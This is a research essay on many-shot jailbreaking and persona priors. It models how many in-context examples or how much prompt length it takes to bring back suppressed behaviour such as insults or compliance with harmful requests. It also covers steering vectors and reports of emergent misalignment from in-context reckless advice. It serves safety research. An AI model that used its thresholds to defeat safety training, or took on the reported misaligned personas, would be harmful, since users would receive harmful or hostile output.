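Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the evidence from the nth sentence falls as n^(−η), provided η is less than 1. The total evidence then still grows without limit, but the prompt has to be longer. *Belief Dynamics* later fitted a law of the same form to personas.

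Beyond that range, the conclusion weakens and then fails. If the first example supplies 1 nat of evidence and the nth supplies 1/n nats, the total grows only logarithmically, and overcoming a prior of 10⁻⁶ takes about 560,000 examples. If the nth example supplies 1/n² nats, the total never exceeds about 1.64 nats, which raises the odds about fivefold. The behavior then stays suppressed in a prompt of any length, even though every example adds some evidence.

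A more basic objection is that the examples themselves may not bring the behavior back, since Kim and colleagues found that the length of the context mattered more than its content. Varying the number of examples that filled a 128,000-token prompt from 128 to 2,048 affected only when the temporary dip in the success rate began.

This is hard to explain on the evidence account, because a long prompt with no examples of the behavior contains little that favors the suppressed persona, and polite examples should count against that persona. If length alone can weaken the effect of a model's training, part of every shot curve may come from length.

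A small extension of the Bayesian law makes the problem concrete. Let T be the length of the prompt in tokens and h the effect of each token on the log-odds:

ln(odds) = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + gn + hT

If every shot has τ tokens, a researcher who fits a model using only the number of shots will estimate the evidence per shot as g + hτ. The table gives the threshold for a prior of 10⁻⁶ when only the examples matter (g = 0.1, h = 0) and when only the length matters (g = 0, h = 0.0001).

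| Tokens per shot | Only examples matter | Only length matters |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 138 shots, 8,800 tokens | 2,160 shots, 138,000 tokens |
| 1,000 | 138 shots, 138,000 tokens | 138 shots, 138,000 tokens |

The two explanations give identical curves when shots are 1,000 tokens long, but their curves differ by a factor of sixteen when shots are short. Most published shot curves use examples of one typical length, so those curves alone can't distinguish g from h.

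The equal-length control described earlier would separate the effect of length from that of evidence if researchers ran it at several lengths and varied how many of the dialogues showed the behavior. The rise from an empty prompt to one filled with neutral dialogue estimates the effect of length. The further rise with examples of the behavior, at the same length, estimates the effect of the evidence. Kim and colleagues relied on success rates, measuring each on 50 requests, but success rates alone could miss small effects.

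The choice of behavior would also help separate the effect of length from the effect of the examples. Length could plausibly weaken a refusal, since a model that stops refusing just answers the question. It is much harder to see how length alone could make a model insult someone who asked about basil, or label cheerful sentences "negative", because the model has to get those specific patterns from the examples. The return of insults therefore supports the evidence account more strongly than the return of answers to harmful requests does. The instruction in the prompt matters too. When Kim and colleagues replaced an instruction encouraging the behavior with a safe one, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length.

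A prompt's length might itself be evidence. If post-training uses mostly short conversations, a very long prompt is less typical of the assistant than of the documents in the original training data, so it would favor other personas whatever it contained. In the theorem's terms, long texts would be more probable under H than under S. The evidence account would then still hold formally, but the number of examples would no longer measure the evidence, and developers would need to train on long, ordinary conversations as well as on prompts full of examples.

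### Is the context long enough?

The theorem allows prompts of any length, but every real model has a limit. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, because a better-trained model needs a longer prompt before the behavior returns. How well this works depends on the size of the context window and on which law the model follows.

The longest tests of Claude 2.0 averaged 340 tokens per shot. At that length, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 376 shots, one of a million tokens about 2,900, and one of 10 million tokens, the longest in Epoch AI's data, about 29,000. Solving the threshold formulas for the prior gives the value that training would have to reach to keep the behavior's probability below one half when examples fill the whole window. The figures are for a yes/no answer with no floor, and the power-law columns again use minus the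 logarithm of the prior as the starting level.

| Window (tokens) | Bayesian, 0.1 nats | Bayesian, 0.01 nats | Power law, α = 0.8 | Power law, α = 0.4 | Power law, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.02 | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹²⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| 10 million | 10⁻¹²⁷⁷ | 10⁻¹²⁸ | 10⁻¹¹³¹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.004 |

Wolf and colleagues estimated priors of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³. With those priors, at 0.1 nats per shot, the behavior would return after 180 to 300 shots, which fit in a window of 128,000 tokens. Under a power law with a slope of 0.4, it would return after about 3,400 to 12,000 shots, or 1.2 to 4.2 million tokens, which would fit in a 10-million-token window but not a million-token one. With a slope of 0.2, even a prior of 10⁻⁸ would require 12 million shots, far more than any window can hold.

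In a window of a million tokens, a low prior does not remove a behavior with a steep curve, because no realistic training would lower the prior to the required 10⁻¹²⁸. If the curve is shallow, a prior of a few percent is low enough to keep the behavior suppressed. The slope therefore matters more than the prior, and the laws disagree most at lengths where researchers have the fewest measurements. Kim and colleagues tested up to 2,048 examples, but they measured success rates rather than the probabilities these laws describe.

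A larger context window also removes less protection than its size suggests. Models often use only part of a long prompt well, as Epoch AI's benchmarks showed, and examples that a model effectively ignores provide no evidence. But developers are working to make models better at reading long documents, which would remove this accidental safeguard.

### The form of the argument that survives

The claim that any behavior with a nonzero probability will return given a long enough prompt is false without further conditions. A model that insults one user in a million regardless of its prompt is a counterexample, and so is any model for which the total evidence from examples has an upper limit.

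Some prompt will bring the behavior back if a model's distribution over long texts contains a component that shows the behavior, that component's weight does not shrink as texts get longer, and its text keeps adding evidence for it without limit. Further training that only lowers the weight makes the required prompt longer, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the weight falls. The failures of Bayesian updating that Falck and colleagues and others found don't affect this result, but they do undermine any attempt to use it to calculate the exact number of examples needed.

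Whether a given model meets the theorem's conditions is an empirical question. Models with ordinary post-training have mostly behaved as though they do, with curves that keep falling over the lengths tested. A model trained on prompts full of bad examples might not meet them, but its developer could not establish this by showing that the behavior is rare in an empty prompt, because the theorem allows the behavior to be arbitrarily rare there and still return.

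## What the number of examples says about prior concentration

Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns one badly behaved source and its weight ρ. But a language model learns from text by many writers, so it could answer as many personas besides the helpful assistant. Prior concentration is the share of the model's prior on the assistant persona before the prompt contains any examples. If that share is 99.9%, the other 0.1% is spread over every other persona the model could adopt, such as a rude assistant, a pirate or a conspiracy theorist.

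A prior that strongly favors the assistant should take more examples to overturn, but the shot threshold also depends on how much evidence each example carries and which alternative the examples favor. The threshold alone is therefore a poor measure of concentration.

### Post-training as selection among characters

The idea that post-training narrows a distribution over characters is several years old. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, named it and collected the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a base model has to learn the ways many different people think and write in order to predict novels, speeches and forum threads, and that post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant.

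In its formal version, *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training episode as evidence about who the Assistant is. Training on a question x with the answer y shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted y. The result is still a distribution over these hypotheses, so the prompt can shift it further. On this view, a prompt full of harmful examples works because it is overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with every request.

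Some of the evidence that post-training selects from characters the model already has comes from models' activations. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in these activations that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues add that today's tools may detect reused representations more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward their view.

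A strictly literal version of the account is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Suppose each of InstructGPT's 13,000 or so supervised prompts had supplied 0.1 nats of evidence for a polite assistant over a rude one. Canceling the total of 1,300 nats would take 13,000 rude examples of the same strength. But Claude 2.0 insulted users half the time after about 8 shots, and Wolf and colleagues put the log-odds in Llama models at 18 to 30 nats. Either a typical training episode provides almost no evidence about rudeness, or the effects of training do not add up the way evidence does. The second possibility is plausible, because training changes a model less once it already gives the desired answer.

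Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is too strong. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a math problem and a dangerous request. It continued with "heads", which meant the math problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If post-training had only changed the model's picture of the Assistant, the two outcomes should have stayed about equally likely, because the coin flip was in the user's message.

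The account also leaves open where the assistant persona ends. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and describes a view in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. An assistant built that way shares fragments with the personas it competes with. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether an assistant that turns sarcastic when a user is rude is still the same persona. A figure for concentration means little unless they state what they counted as the assistant.

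Concentration also depends on the format of the prompt. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, and the model continued it as if it were a line in a code file. The Assistant may have nearly all the prior probability in a chat and very little in plain text.

### Refusals, robustness and pairwise odds

Models with different priors can have the same refusal rate. Suppose one model gives its assistant persona 99.99% of the prior, and that assistant refuses 97% of harmful requests. A second model gives its assistant 97% of the prior and the other 3% to a persona that always complies, and its assistant always refuses. With no examples, both models refuse about 97% of harmful requests. If each shot adds 0.1 nats of evidence for a compliant persona, that persona overtakes the assistant after about 35 shots in the second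 model, but needs at least 92 in the first. A high refusal rate also doesn't guarantee that the assistant is the one refusing, since another persona, such as a nervous bureaucrat, might refuse most requests too.

Robustness is broader than prior concentration because it covers resistance to any kind of prompt. A model can also be robust to examples without having a concentrated prior. If it treats a dialogue in its prompt as a script that someone pasted in, as Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model may have done, the examples provide no evidence, so the concentration of its prior doesn't matter.

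A shot curve comes closest to measuring the odds between the assistant and one particular alternative. Two models could both keep 0.1% of their prior outside the assistant but distribute it differently. In the first, all of it is on a rude assistant. In the second, a thousand characters share it equally, so the rude assistant has one millionth of the prior. The rude assistant would take over after 69 shots in the first model and 138 in the second, although both priors are equally concentrated on the assistant. Training could likewise move prior from the rude assistant to a sarcastic one, which would raise the threshold for insults without changing the assistant's share.

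### Why a threshold can't measure concentration

The number of examples at which a suppressed persona takes over doesn't by itself determine even the prior odds against that persona, because this threshold is the prior log-odds against it divided by the evidence each example adds. Suppose one model gives the persona a prior of 10⁻⁴ and gains 0.1 nats of evidence for it from each example. The persona takes over after about 92 examples. If another model gives it a prior of 10⁻⁸ but gains 0.3 nats per example, the persona takes over after about 61. Ranking the models by threshold would wrongly suggest that the second had the weaker prior against the behavior.

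A single threshold is not enough to determine the prior, because the result also depends on how much evidence each shot provides. The table gives the prior implied by a threshold of exactly 100 shots at different amounts of evidence per shot.

| Evidence per shot | Prior of the suppressed persona |
|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 12% |
| 0.05 nats | 0.7% |
| 0.1 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.3 nats | 10⁻¹³ |

The evidence probably varies this much between personas. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and compared how probable each summary was under the character's prompt and under the plain Assistant. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is the evidence the text carries for the character over the Assistant. It was close to zero for the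 librarian and large for the pirate and the dragon. A few lines of pirate talk would therefore bring out the pirate persona even if its prior were tiny, while examples from a librarian might never separate her from the Assistant.

G. also tested which texts the model would claim as its own. Speaking as the Assistant, it claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. When the model played one of the eight most distinctive characters, its claims depended on how much better that character predicted a text than the Assistant did. For seven of those eight characters, the Assistant was among the three comparison personas, out of 23, that best predicted the claims. G. reads this as an implicit Bayesian test with the Assistant as the standard alternative. That reading fits a prior with most of its weight on the Assistant, but G. offers it as a hypothesis, and the evidence is correlational.

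A full shot curve gives more information than its threshold alone. Under the Bayesian law, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/g shots, where g is the evidence per shot. That is 44 shots for the model with g = 0.1 nats and 15 for the model with g = 0.3 nats, so a tester with both curves could recover both priors.

Inferring the prior from the number of shots in this way works only if every shot carries the same evidence. If later shots carry less, as in the law from *Belief Dynamics*, the inferred prior depends heavily on the discount α. Suppose the log-odds grow as n^(1−α), and the probability of the behavior reaches one half at 92 shots, where the log-odds are rising by 0.1 nats per shot. The implied prior log-odds against the behavior are 9.2/(1 − α) nats. With no discount the prior is 10⁻⁴, with α = 0.5 it is 10⁻⁸, and with α = 0.75 it is 10⁻¹⁶. Measuring how often the behavior occurs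 with no shots may not show which estimate is right, because that rate is a poor guide to the prior.

### Steering as a separate handle on the prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a way to change the prior while holding the examples fixed. Steering with strength m, as described earlier, adds a·m to the log-odds of a persona. This would follow if the network represents the persona as a direction in its activations and the log-odds rise in a straight line along that direction. With b for the prior log-odds, and γ and α as before, the threshold becomes

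n*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The researchers built each steering vector from questions paired with two answers, one that fits the persona and one that doesn't. They recorded the activations at the last token for both sets of answers and subtracted one average from the other. They then looked for the layer where adding the vector had the most effect, and found that it usually worked in only one or a few layers.

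The personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each came with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a model could not match a persona by repeating one word, and a vector that only favored "Yes" would not have looked like a change of persona. For each of the 825 combinations of 25 prompt lengths and 33 steering strengths, the team drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a new final question. The fit used only four constants (a, b, γ and α) per persona to describe all 825 combinations. The correlation between predicted and measured behavior was 0.98 for these five personas and 0.87 for traits the model already favored, such as an interest in science.

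The models with priors of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ illustrate how steering helps, if we assume that one unit of steering adds 4.6 nats in both.

| Steering strength | Threshold, prior 10⁻⁴, 0.1 nats | Threshold, prior 10⁻⁸, 0.3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 61 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 38 |
| 2 | 0 | 31 |

The ranking reverses once the steering is strong enough. With no examples, the model with the weaker prior reaches a probability of one half at a steering strength of 2 and the other model reaches it at 4, which matches the order of their priors. This comparison assumes that a is the same in both models, but in practice it differs. A researcher can measure a by steering without examples and tracking how fast the log-odds rise, then calculate b from the strength at which the probability reaches one half. The thresholds alone would give only the ratios a/g and b/g, not the scale of the prior.

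This method is limited for the very low priors that developers care about most. The effect of steering was close to linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that. If one unit of steering adds 4.6 nats and the effect stays linear up to a strength of 3, steering can raise the probability to one half only for priors above about 10⁻⁶. Estimating lower priors requires extrapolation. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. Those models may have no direction for the persona, or the researchers' procedure may have failed to find it.

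One of the paper's experiments fits the theory badly. After the team scaled the steering vectors to the same length, those taken from prompts with many examples had a weaker effect than those taken from a single question. If examples and steering move the same belief, we might expect the many-example vectors to work at least as well, and the team doesn't have an explanation for why they didn't.

Because b gives the odds of one persona against everything else, it doesn't measure concentration either. The researchers name the restriction to two alternatives as a limitation.

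An activation-based method could in principle measure many alternatives at once. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on sequences from a known set of tasks, such as rolls of differently weighted dice. Each task corresponded to a vector inside the network. Partway through a sequence, the activations were close to a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that approximated the exact Bayesian posterior. When they applied the method to the persona setting of *Belief Dynamics*, the weights in an instruct model also changed as a posterior would as examples accumulated. But they could check the weights against the exact posterior only in the small networks, where they had chosen the prior. Nobody knows the true prior over personas in a commercial model, so the agreement there concerns how the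 weights change and can't confirm where they start.

### Persona, task or pattern

All of this assumes that the examples are evidence about a persona. They might instead be evidence about a task ("answer these questions the way a psychopath would"), or a pattern that the model continues. The results in *Belief Dynamics* can't distinguish between these explanations, because the paper's law also predicted how the model learned the swapped sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96, and that learning can be explained without a persona.

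If eight examples of reckless financial advice only teach the model a task, its advice on loneliness should not change, but if they suggest that the adviser is a reckless person, the advice on loneliness should also become reckless. The second outcome is called emergent misalignment, a broad change in behavior that follows from narrow bad examples. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, when the model began to express a wish to harm people. Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in the prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights.

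Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what in the prompt causes the effect. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports. In one version of the prompt, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers to users, and in the other, the same text appeared as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, and the team repeated the test with ten different sets of eight. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

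Presenting the advice as an assistant's answers raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. When the advice was presented as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so the team also scored a set of 35 that did not, including questions about wishes, philosophy and creative writing.

| Advice | As an assistant's answers | As documents |
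|---|---|---|
| Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The carry-over to philosophy is hard to explain if the examples only taught a task or a surface pattern, but it is what one would expect if they were evidence about a character. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Claude 2.0 did not answer questions about deception after seeing examples only about discrimination. However, the two experiments were run at different times and used different requests, and giving dangerous advice to an innocent questioner may reveal more about character than answering a forbidden question on one topic.

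The contrast with documents matters for the Bayesian law because it means the evidence per shot does not depend on the text alone. A reckless passage by a third party is weak evidence of how the next speaker will behave. Liu and colleagues also kept the question-and-answer layout but labeled the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases, and the rate stayed at zero, so the layout alone did not raise it. Telling the model to keep to the style of the context raised the rate to 54% when the context contained bad advice and left it at zero when the context contained sound advice of the same length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following, without any change of persona, would also predict this last result.

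The rates alone don't determine the prior. If a misaligned persona always gave misaligned answers, a rate of 30% after eight shots would mean about 1 nat of evidence per shot for a prior of 10⁻⁴, or about 0.5 nats for a prior of 10⁻². But the persona might instead have taken over completely and given misaligned answers to only 30% of the questions. In finance, the rate increased on only 21 of the 35 unrelated questions.

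For financial advice, the gap between the two presentations was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as Gemini refused more often. A law with three personas can produce this pattern, though one with two can't. Suppose the reckless adviser has a prior of 10⁻² and gains 1 nat per example, and a wary assistant that has recognized a planted pattern has a prior of 10⁻⁵ and gains 1.5 nats. The adviser then leads from about 5 examples to about 14, and then the wary assistant takes over. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows that a change that begins at a threshold measured with short prompts can be temporary.

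The effect also varied across models: it was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models did not show it consistently, even at 128 shots. The unaffected models may have more concentrated priors, or they may just give such examples little weight as evidence. Either could produce a rate of zero, so the results don't distinguish between them. Many of the open models refused or became incoherent, which is a further reason not to treat their results as evidence about personas.

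### From base model to assistant

The same kind of experiment can also run in reverse, using examples to bring out assistant behavior in a base model with no post-training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this with Llama 2 and Mistral models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their prompt described a helpful and harmless assistant, then gave a few questions with polite, well-organized answers. With three examples, it was 1,011 tokens long. They tested the models on 1,000 instructions, and OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The table gives the average scores, with a dash where they reported no test.

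| Model | No examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 8 examples | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | – | 4.33 | 4.37 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.62 | 4.74 | – | 4.67 |

With three examples, the two stronger base models outscored their post-trained versions on this test. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with no examples to 4.29 with three and 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for the post-trained model. These are old models, and the judges may have rewarded the polished style that the examples taught. Still, the base models could clearly already produce an assistant-like character, and very little text was enough to elicit it.

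The assistant's prior is hard to estimate from the number of examples because the description at the top of the prompt also supplied evidence, probably a lot of it. Three plain examples without the description or the polished style got Llama 2 7B only to 3.18, although that test removed both at once and so doesn't isolate the description's effect. If the whole prompt supplied 3 nats of evidence, the assistant needed a prior of about 1 in 21 to reach even odds. If it supplied 10 nats, a prior of 1 in 22,000 would have been enough. The small number of examples therefore shows that the assistant was not vanishingly rare among the base model's characters, but leaves its share uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The share is probably larger in newer base models because, as Marks and colleagues note, their training data includes text about earlier AI assistants.

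Lin and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models token by token. When the post-trained model wrote an answer, each token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed most on stylistic tokens such as "However" and "Thank", on expressions of caution or refusal, and near the start of the answer. This fits a prior over speakers, because both models mostly continue in the same way once the opening words have established who is talking. However, much of any English sentence is predictable whoever is speaking, so the 77.7% is weaker evidence that the models are similar than it seems.

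Comparing the two directions for a single pair of personas would show how far post-training had moved the odds between them. Arora and colleagues did roughly this for unsafe behaviors when they compared the Llama base and instruct models, and they found lower priors after instruction tuning. To estimate overall concentration, a researcher would need to repeat this for a large panel of personas, use full curves or steering to separate the prior from the evidence, and add up the priors of all the alternatives. The largest prior would dominate the sum, so lowering the rude assistant's from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would make no visible difference if a sarcastic assistant's were 10⁻³. Because the panel could have missed a persona, the total would give only an upper limit on how concentrated the prior is.
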